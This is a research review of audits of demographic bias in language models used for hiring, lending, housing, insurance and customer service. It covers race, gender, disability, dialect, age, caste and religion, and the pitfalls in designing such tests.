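A model that identifies a request as a fairness test may answer it differently than it would an ordinary application. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated this by showing each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asking about the request's purpose. In one version of the question, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in the other it answered in its own words.

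| Four applications in one request | Requests where the model tied all four | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, names suggesting different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same content, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names suggesting different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

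The models nearly always recognised the obvious test, in which the same application appeared under four names, and they tied all four applicants every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show that the models were concealing a racial preference. A tie between identical applications is a reasonable answer, so this kind of test provides no information about bias.

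The list influenced the answers. Models chose "fairness test" for 74% of requests that contained no comparison between groups, but rarely suggested it unprompted. Their free-form answers are therefore better evidence that varying the quality of the applications hid the purpose of the test. In those answers, models never described a request with only one application as a fairness test, so recognition may be less of a problem for audits that submit one résumé at a time. Neither question shows whether a model recognised the test while making the original decision.

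### The order of the applicants

An applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic signal. In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more.

A tester who always lists the white applicant first can mistake an effect of position for racial bias. Rotating the order prevents this, and Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the order across groups. Business software, however, has to list someone first. Listing people in the order they applied gives the advantage of being listed first to early applicants. Alphabetical order could favour groups whose surnames tend to begin with early letters, though the experiment did not test this.

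### Other ways a test can mislead

Names can signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex. Both results concern human employers. Language models may also respond to how common a name is, as in Wilson and Caliskan's ranking experiment.

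A name may also be too weak a signal of race. Some employers may not notice it, and many Black applicants do not have distinctively Black names. In Törnberg's tests, dialect had a much larger effect than names, so a model that passes a name test may still penalise applicants for how they write.

A test that uses invented résumés may miss a small bias in yes-or-no decisions if it includes no borderline applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 applications for each kind of decision, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to other applicants. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding language about cultural fit, but racial and gender bias stayed very small in the three models tested.

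A mistake in assigning names can create the appearance of bias where there is none. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points under one version. They then found that their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01 points. *Minimal But Conditional* similarly reports that most of an apparent preference for older candidates came from how the researchers had constructed the résumés.

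Some ranking tests forbid ties, so a model given identical applications has to choose arbitrarily, and the order of the list can determine the result. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties for this reason. Their results therefore do not rule out bias in rankings that forbid ties, such as when an employer's software must put every applicant in a strict order.

Many audits also turn off the models' written reasoning, which makes them cheaper and easier to repeat. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did so for its newer OpenAI models, and Vohra and Ravikiran did so for every model except Gemini, where reasoning could not be turned off. When they turned reasoning on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This small exploratory test suggests that an audit without reasoning may overstate the bias of a product that uses it.

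Most published audits test a model with short instructions, while applicants encounter a product with its own instructions, documents and cut-off. The results hardly changed when Vohra and Ravikiran had the models submit decisions through a software function instead of as text, but the cut-off matters more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points came from a test in which it accepted 91% of candidates. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten would have to measure the gap at its own cut-off, where it could be larger or smaller. At that cut-off, a gap of 2.12 points would be enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

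## What tests of hiring, lending and other decisions have found

Tests of language models in hiring have not found a consistently favoured group. Newer models mostly treat applicants alike regardless of name or slightly favour women and Black applicants, but the same model can favour a group when it recommends interviews and disadvantage it when it estimates salaries. Tests of lending have found larger gaps, mostly against Black and Hispanic applicants or neighbourhoods, in models that are small or now old. There is much less evidence on housing, insurance and customer service.

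### Race and gender in 361,000 résumés

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from real-world data and added a name that signalled gender and race. A paired test would have given every group identical résumés, whereas this study relied on random draws, which make the groups' average qualifications practically equal in a sample this large.

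The table compares each group with white men. The last column shows the difference in the chance of scoring at least 80. About 35% of all applicants scored that high.

| Group | Average score | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 points | −1.4 percentage points |

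Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women, while Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men. A test of race alone would have missed most of these differences because they partly cancel. The average gap between Black and white applicants was 0.074 points, too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the average gap of a third of a point out of 100 comes from a few applicants who lost a whole five-point step, and some of them fell below the cut-off. An employer that checked only the four-fifths rule would not detect this gap. If the four groups were the same size, about 33.2% of Black men and 36.3% of Black women would score at least 80, an impact ratio of 0.91, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

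The results hardly changed when the researchers added a real job posting to the prompt, with or without a statement about equal opportunity. The applicant's state may have affected the results. Women had a larger advantage, and Black men a smaller penalty, in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas. This is weak evidence that the model responded to local politics, because the comparison covered only five states.

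The study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, reports results for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers write that all five gave women higher scores and that most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The size of the gaps varied, and the figures in the table apply only to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

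### Fourteen models and one apparent reversal

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave 13 later models the same yes-or-no interview test as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. A positive gap means the model favoured white names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
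|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | n/a |
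| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

† The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names or men. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Since the 13 models come from eight developers, this is good evidence that newer models do not mark down Black or female names in this task.

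The evidence about older models is much weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023, so the claim that bias reversed direction after that year depends on it alone. Its racial gap is close to that of human employers, but its gender gap depends on the test. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women when it scored résumés, but in this study it favoured men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two further studies of a single version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but found discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

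The researchers suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This fits Wang, Shen and Thaler's finding that post-training strengthened the advantages of women and Black candidates. However, the models differ in more than age. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B within a few months of each other, and only the smaller one clearly favoured Black names.

Most of these gaps are small, but the largest, which disadvantages men, could matter legally. Claude 3 Haiku answered "yes" for roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79. It is the only model in the study that would fail the four-fifths rule.

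An average gap near zero can also hide many changed answers. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, but the changes favoured white and Black names almost equally often. The model accepted only 13% of applicants, so more than two in five of those it accepted under a white name were rejected under the paired Black name. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary instability in the model's answers rather than a reaction to the names, but the result is just as arbitrary for a rejected applicant.

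### Why salary estimates still favour men

By contrast, the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected averaged about 1% to 3% higher for men in every combination of model and recruiter role. When GPT-4o mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the gap averaged $899. Men also had the higher average within each of the six racial and ethnic groups, and the gap persisted under 48 ways of analysing the data. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

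GPT-4o mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no interview test but estimated lower salaries for them. These results are compatible because recommending someone for an interview and estimating their salary are different tasks. A model that has learned from its training data that women tend to earn less could predict lower pay for a woman and still recommend her for an interview. Keita and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, an employer that uses one model for both tasks could interview more women and offer them lower salaries.

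The applications also differed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* changed only names, while Keita and colleagues also used gendered wording. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in their tests, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

The two studies tested only some of the same models. Keita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families, so their results provide little evidence about the newest models.

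A model may also treat names alike because it does not connect them with race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), researchers signalled a user's race in several ways and asked models to infer it. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names and 9.7% from dialect. Failure to infer race cannot be the whole explanation, since dialect had a much larger effect than names in Törnberg's tests.

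Adding a name to a résumé can change its score, whichever racial group the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Claude model rated a well-qualified finance applicant higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while a Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with any of the three. An employer that removes names from only some applications could therefore create score differences unrelated to race.

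Tests of more groups give equally mixed results. *FAIRE* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured résumés that signalled an Asian applicant, while Llama 3.3 70B penalised them more than those of any other group. *Minimal But Conditional* found very little racial bias overall, but the one open-weight model it tested reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

### Real applicants and a vendor's own product

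Invented résumés allow clean comparisons but cannot show how a model's recommendations would be distributed among an employer's actual applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job to compare nine language models with Match Score. Match Score is a product of Eightfold, a recruitment software company that employs all four researchers.

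The researchers removed names and other personal details, had each model score each candidate's fit for the job, and counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median. They compared selection rates by candidates' self-reported race and gender. The table shows the rates for five of the seven racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
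|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% | 66.3% |
| Native American | 59.3% | 46.2% | 66.9% |

The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 across the nine language models, compared with 0.957 for Match Score. These ratios mainly reflect gaps other than the one between Black and white candidates. For example, GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, and its 95% confidence interval extends above 0.8. GPT-4o selected Black candidates at 96% of the rate for white candidates.

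The models never received the names, so the gaps are not evidence that they treated identical candidates differently. Groups may have differed in experience or applied to different kinds of jobs. The models may also have picked up on proxies for group membership in the remaining text, but this design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results do show that removing names would not guarantee equal selection rates.

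Match Score also predicted past outcomes better. Given one candidate who had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job and one who had not, it would rank the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data but gave the language models no examples, which gave its product an advantage. The measure of accuracy also counts employers' past decisions as correct. If those employers used Eightfold's software, its scores may have influenced some of those decisions.

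An independent replication would be more convincing, especially if it used a stricter cut-off, because the models selected more than half of the candidates in most groups.

### Mortgage decisions when the model knows the applicant's race

In early research on lending, the prompt stated the applicant's race outright instead of suggesting it through a name. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real American mortgage applications, with six versions of each that combined two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

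To put the approval gap in familiar terms, the researchers estimated the equation

chance of approval = loan's own baseline + 0.043 × credit score − 0.085 × Black,

where "Black" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and the credit score is in standard deviations of 61 points. Being Black lowered the chance of approval by as much as losing 0.085 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2 standard deviations, or about 120 points of credit score. This conversion assumes that every extra point has the same effect, although the researchers tested only scores of 640, 715 and 790.

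The model is now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, covers eight models, but all were available by April 2024. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval gaps varied more, partly because the smaller Llama 3 model approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus recommended approval 9.8 percentage points less often for Black applicants, and it answered only 74% of the requests that described an applicant as Black, compared with nearly all of those for white applicants. If a lender's software treated a refusal as an incomplete application, the applicants whose requests were refused would face a delay because of their race.

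The gaps were largest for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan, the higher rate would cost about $35,700 over 30 years. Hispanic applicants also received worse recommendations than white applicants, though the gap was smaller. Applicants aged 70 were approved 1.6 points less often than those aged 30, and their interest rates were 0.17 points higher. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

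*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 loans with known repayment records to examine whether more frequent defaults could give lenders a commercial reason to charge one racial group higher interest rates. After accounting for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, it found no significant racial difference in late payments or in the rates lenders had charged. GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates also showed no significant racial difference when the prompt omitted race. When the prompt included race, the model's suggested rates were 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers.

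This makes default risk an unlikely justification, but does not exclude it. The estimate for late payments is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction, and the sample contains only approved borrowers.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five open models far less information, in the simplest case only a man's race and credit score. They too found that minority applicants fared worse overall, but one Mistral model was more likely to approve Black applicants with low credit scores than white applicants with the same scores, even though it suggested higher interest rates for them. Cook and Kazinnik describe their experiment as a worst case and acknowledge that lenders do not normally let a language model decide by itself.

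### Names and neighbourhoods in lending

A lender would rarely tell its software an applicant's race, so tests that use proxies for race are more realistic. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with a name, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3 and its interest gap from 0.35 points to 0.10. When they instead named the city in each state with the highest or lowest share of Black residents, the approval gap was not statistically significant and the interest gap was 0.06 points.

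When the test used names, the model's bias was about as large as the unexplained gaps in human lending. Cook and Kazinnik cite research in which minority borrowers paid 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points more interest than other borrowers with similar observable risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, puts the remaining gap in denials at 1 to 2 percentage points and attributes at least part of it to risk factors that researchers cannot directly observe. The human gaps are therefore an uncertain measure of discrimination, whereas the model's gap comes from the names alone.

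A newer test found much larger effects from the neighbourhood. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used real applications that lenders had denied in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers gave each application to four small open models twice, once describing the original neighbourhood and once describing a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income, without changing the applicant's finances. They compared 8,373 such pairs across 15 combinations of state and minority group.

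| Model | Average increase in denials for minority neighbourhoods | Combinations with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 points | 15 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 points | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 points | 2 of 15 |

The largest gap in denial rates was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications when they came from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% when the same applications came from white ones. Llama-Open-Finance, a version of the model with extra training in finance, had a smaller but still large average gap.

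Mistral's decisions were nearly equal, but the reasons it gave for denials differed by neighbourhood. The models had to explain each denial by choosing from nine standard reasons. When Mistral denied both versions of an application in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of the versions from white ones. An applicant denied for "other" has no specific problem to fix, such as a debt to pay off. An audit that counted only approvals would have missed this difference.

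Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 8B cited insufficient collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the size of the loan relative to the property was identical. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history more often, although the prompt didn't include any. The models were also not simply reproducing the original lenders' reasoning. Of all the reasons that a model or the lender gave, an average of only 21% to 40% were given by both.

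The gaps would probably differ in size in a lender's actual system. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority percentage as a number, a much clearer signal than an address. It also omitted credit scores, so the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight. The researchers used a generic prompt format rather than the one each developer had used in training, and they did not test any large commercial model.

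### Housing, insurance and customer service

In housing, the better-documented risk is steering, or directing people to different neighbourhoods because of their race. American investigators have long tested for it by sending buyers of different races but similar needs to the same estate agent. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes the first such audit of GPT-4, from 2024. The audit found that the model steered people by race, and that when the prompt did not mention race, its recommendations most resembled those for white people.

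The audit, which *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) attributes to Liu and colleagues, examined recommendations from an old model, not decisions. A person who receives a poor recommendation can still search elsewhere, but a tenant rejected by a landlord's software has no such choice. Results on steering also cannot show how a model would screen tenants.

There is even less evidence about insurance. Bowen and colleagues name insurance underwriting as a use in which similar bias could do harm, but they tested only mortgages. Insurers often use an applicant's address for legitimate reasons, such as the local risk of flooding or theft, so the neighbourhood results from lending are a good reason to test insurance software. Those results do not show how large the bias would be, because an insurer's model would be given different information and a different task.

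The closest evidence on customer service comes from models that give advice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an audit that used 42 prompt templates and found less favourable advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, with the worst outcomes for Black women. A company's chatbot often has the customer's name, so a similar bias could affect a refund or a complaint. But the chatbot usually follows the company's rules, which may leave it little discretion. A useful test would send the same complaint under different names and in different dialects, then compare refunds, waiting times and how often the chatbot passed the customer to a person.

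### Comparing tasks and generations of models

A model's result in one task can be a poor guide to its result in another. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names most strongly of the 14 models in the interview test, but in the mortgage test it penalised mostly Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods more than any of the other three models. An employer and a lender could therefore audit it and reach opposite conclusions, and both could be right about their own use.

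The two tests used different signals and different tasks, so they cannot show which change caused the difference in results. Bowen and colleagues' results suggest that the signal alone matters a great deal, since GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was more than six times as large when race was stated as when only a name suggested it. The difference between the two tests would also fit Törnberg's suggestion that developers have mainly corrected the biases that auditors look for.

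The evidence that newer models are less biased against Black and female applicants comes mainly from tests of names on résumés, and it applies only partly to lending. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five recent models included loan decisions and found no significant difference between names, but it did not vary the applicant's neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues found gaps in their neighbourhood test of small models. Lenders should check for this risk, but someone would need to repeat the test on large current models to learn whether they have the same gaps.

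Several newer models also show bias in hiring, slightly favouring women or Black applicants in short tests. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in that direction when they added realistic context. A business that switches from an older model to a newer one may therefore replace one bias with the opposite bias.

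## Effects on marginalised groups

Most tests of bias in language models compare Black applicants with white ones or women with men. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly all the experiments with fictitious job applications published from 2005 to 2020. It found that human employers discriminated against disabled, older and less attractive applicants at least as severely as against applicants from visible ethnic groups. There is less research on how models treat the first three groups, and nearly all of it simulates decisions about invented people.

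### Disabled people

Keita and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related awards to an otherwise identical résumé, and GPT-4 ranked it lower. An award normally helps an applicant, so the mention of disability apparently hurt the ranking more than the award helped it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies have mostly had similar results.

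Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how answers to the voluntary disability question on many job application forms affect models' choices of candidates. They asked five smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, to choose among three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One reported a present or past disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. In about 102,000 trials covering 16 occupations, all five models chose the candidate who reported no disability most often. Declining to answer did not reliably avoid the penalty. Two models chose candidates who declined to answer more often than those who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

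Mistral 7B generated one explanation in which the absence of a disability was a sign that the candidate was confident and had never needed accommodations. This inference was poor even by the prompt's definition of disability, which included diabetes, migraine and past cancer.

The models had to choose between otherwise identical candidates, so even a slight preference could decide every choice. This makes the experiment good evidence of the bias's direction but not of its size. Wang and colleagues' 6% average penalty is a better estimate because their candidates also differed in qualifications. An employer can withhold answers to a disability question from the model, but proxies such as employment gaps and awards are harder to remove.

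People also ask models for advice about their own pay. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, advise Indian technology workers on salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. Their 39,150 prompts kept the worker's record the same and changed one stated characteristic, such as caste, religion or disability. For each pair of answers, *a* and *b*, they calculated

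gap = |*a* − *b*| ÷ average of *a* and *b*.

Under the study's formula, for example, suggested salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees differ by 20%. The average gap across all the models was 20.2%. The formula does not record which group received the higher figure, and it counts erratic answers as well as biased ones, so this average does not mean that any group was penalised by 20%. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups from one prompt to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. For disability, the English results were low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.33, but in every model they were higher than those for religion or caste. Several models repeatedly suggested more money for a worker with no disability than for one with an intellectual disability.

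Models can also describe disabled candidates in demeaning ways. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate. Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of eight harmful patterns, such as doubting the person's independence or admiring them simply for being disabled. Widely used filters for toxic text flagged none of them. Some of the patterns are broad. For example, a remark that disabled people can be as productive as anyone "with the right tools" counted as harmful. The study measured representational harm and did not test whether the wording changed who got the job.

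### Dialect and second-language English

Dialect still affects recent models. In Törnberg's tests, African American Language reduced "yes" answers about ten times as much as a Black name increased them.

There is less evidence about people who learned English as a second language. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, compared interview transcripts from 99 Indian students, who reported professional fluency in English, with 95 from people in the UK and Ireland whose first language was English. They removed names and places, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score each transcript from 1 to 5. Median scores across measures ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for those from the UK and Ireland. After the researchers accounted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and hedging, the gap was still 0.44 points for hireability and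 0.83 for storytelling.

Age and experience could explain much of this difference. All the Indian participants were between 18 and 23, while half of those recruited in the UK and Ireland were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The speech-recognition software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to express the same answers in two varieties of English, as the studies of dialect did.

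The measured gap between groups also depends on the language of the prompts. When Nair and colleagues repeated their prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online in India, the average gap rose from 26.7% to 38.7% in DeepSeek V3.2 and fell from 14.3% to 9.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that serves Hinglish speakers could therefore get a misleading result from an audit in English.

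### Older workers

The few tests for age bias have had mixed results. ChatGPT scored older job applicants higher in a study by Guilbeault and colleagues, but GPT-4 Turbo approved older mortgage applicants slightly less often in a study by Bowen and colleagues.

Age bias is harder to test with résumés than with mortgage applications because older applicants normally have more experience. If a tester gives eight years of experience to both a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old who finished university at 22, the older applicant has 25 unexplained years, and a model that rejects the application may be reacting to the gap. If the tester fills those years with work, the older applicant has far more experience, which could hide a penalty for age. A better design would vary age and experience separately across many résumés and estimate the effect of each. Until researchers do this with current models,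 the shortage of findings on age is weak evidence about whether the bias exists.

### Caste in India

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy that still influences who does which work in India. Indian law gives special protection to the Scheduled Castes, whom others once treated as "untouchable", and to the Scheduled Tribes, which are indigenous communities. Surnames often indicate caste, so researchers can test for caste bias by changing them.

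Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, found a very large bias in older models. In each of 1,000 rounds, they asked ChatGPT to shortlist three of 12 engineering résumés with randomly assigned names. Four surnames came from the Scheduled Castes, four from the Scheduled Tribes and four from the rest of the population. GPT-3.5 gave 84% of the places to the last group and GPT-4 gave it 64%. GPT-3.5 therefore selected about 63% of the last group and 6% of the other two combined, an impact ratio of roughly 0.1. For GPT-4, the ratio was about 0.28.

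The bias may begin with who appears in the training data. When Zaveri and Shah asked the same models to invent workers for a wide range of occupations, Scheduled Caste surnames made up at most 4% of the names in any major occupational division, and Scheduled Tribe surnames at most 1%. These groups make up 17.9% and 15.8% of India's working population, respectively. Zaveri and Shah suggest that the groups appear little in the training data because of unequal internet access, which is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

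Two studies that changed only the names found no overall effect of caste. Rao and colleagues gave each of 50 Indian interview transcripts eight different identities, and GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly by caste. Roy and colleagues put 80 names on each résumé and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting by four recent models, although some individual scores differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a legal résumé 78 under Sneha Yadav and 55 under Sneha Jha. The researchers placed the surnames Nadar and Yadav in the protected groups. They chose these examples afterwards, and the gaps run in both directions, so the examples are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias.

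The disagreement probably has more than one cause. Zaveri and Shah tested older models, and GPT-4 was already less biased than GPT-3.5. They also made the models choose three people out of 12, so a small preference could determine the whole shortlist. A model that scores people one at a time can give them all the same score. Surnames may also be a weak signal of caste. When prompts stated a person's caste in *FairI Tales* (2025), models consistently judged marginalised Dalit and Chamar identities negatively and Brahmin identities positively. Repeating the shortlisting experiment with current models would show how much of the difference comes from the models' age. Until then, Indian employers have most reason to test software that ranks applicants against each other.

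### Religion and nationality

Religious bias varies from model to model. In the pay experiment by Nair and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested higher pay for Jains and lower pay for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 suggested similar pay across religions. *FairI Tales* found that the major religions tended to receive negative judgments, and smaller groups such as Buddhists and Jains positive ones. Belonging to a small religion therefore did not by itself predict worse treatment. Both studies stated the person's religion outright, and neither tested an employer's decision.

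Keita and colleagues came closer to testing such a decision by including Arab applicants in their salary experiment, although an Arab background is an imperfect proxy for being Muslim. Salary differences between ethnic groups were inconsistent across models. This is probably not because the models failed to identify the applicants' backgrounds, since four models recognised the Arab applicants as Arab almost every time in a check on a sample of the applications.

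For migrants, the available evidence concerns job suggestions from older models. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) told five Llama models that a friend had lost a job and might have to return to one of 25 countries, then asked what work the friend should look for. They used 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German. In several cases, the models disproportionately suggested service work or other low-prestige jobs for people from countries such as Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The post-trained version of Llama 3 spread its suggestions much more evenly than its base model, but the base model made far fewer suggestions, so random variation may account for some of its unevenness. A migrant who follows a poor suggestion may apply for worse jobs, but the experiment did not test how a model would screen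 the application.

### People who belong to two groups

The effect of belonging to two groups can differ from the sum of the separate effects. In the GPT-3.5 scores that An, Huang and colleagues collected, white women scored 0.223 points higher than white men, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower. Adding the two effects would put Black women 0.080 points below white men, but they scored 0.379 points higher. Statisticians call this 0.459-point difference an interaction.

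Biases can interact because a model's training text describes Black women as a group with its own associations, rather than as an average of Black men and white women. A cut-off score can also make biases interact, even when their deductions only add up. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7, and an applicant's qualifications merit a 7.5. If the model deducts 0.3 points for either dialect or an employment gap caused by illness, the applicant scores 7.2 and is still interviewed. With both deductions, the applicant scores 6.9 and is not interviewed.

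Several studies have found that bias can depend on a combination of characteristics, such as race and disability. In Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment, Gemma 2 chose Hispanic candidates most often when the profiles did not mention disability, but white candidates most often when every profile disclosed one. With disability disclosed, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B shifted further towards Black candidates. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that some models suggested low-status jobs for women and non-binary people from countries such as Morocco and Costa Rica, even when the results looked balanced by country or gender alone. In the conversations that Phutane and colleagues collected, tokenism and "inspirational" praise increased by 10% to 51% when a disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

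Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant interactions between sex, race and disability in either base or post-trained models. If the separate effects combine without an interaction, their post-trained models would select a disabled Black woman about 14% more often, and a disabled white man about 6% less often, than an equally qualified white man without a disability. Their study is the best evidence on hiring choices because it covers so many models and occupations. But the analysis pools the models, so opposite interactions in different models could cancel out. An employer that relies on one model should still test combinations of characteristics.

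### When many employers use the same model

A mistaken rejection does less damage if the next employer judges the applicant independently. If ten employers each independently reject half of all applicants, about 0.1% of applicants (0.5¹⁰) are rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same result for an applicant every time, 50% are rejected by all ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization and proposes that it increases when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model.

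A shared model can also make a small gap between groups matter much more. In the next example, every screener rejects 50% of group A and 55% of group B.

| | Group A rejected by all ten | Group B rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent screeners | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| One shared model with the same verdict | 50% | 55% |

Whether employers use independent screeners or one shared model, members of group B pass an average of 4.5 screens out of ten, compared with 5 for group A. With independent screeners, almost everyone in both groups passes at least one. With the shared model, the number who pass none is five per hundred higher in group B than in group A. Different models might also have opposite biases that partly offset each other, which cannot happen when every employer uses the same one.

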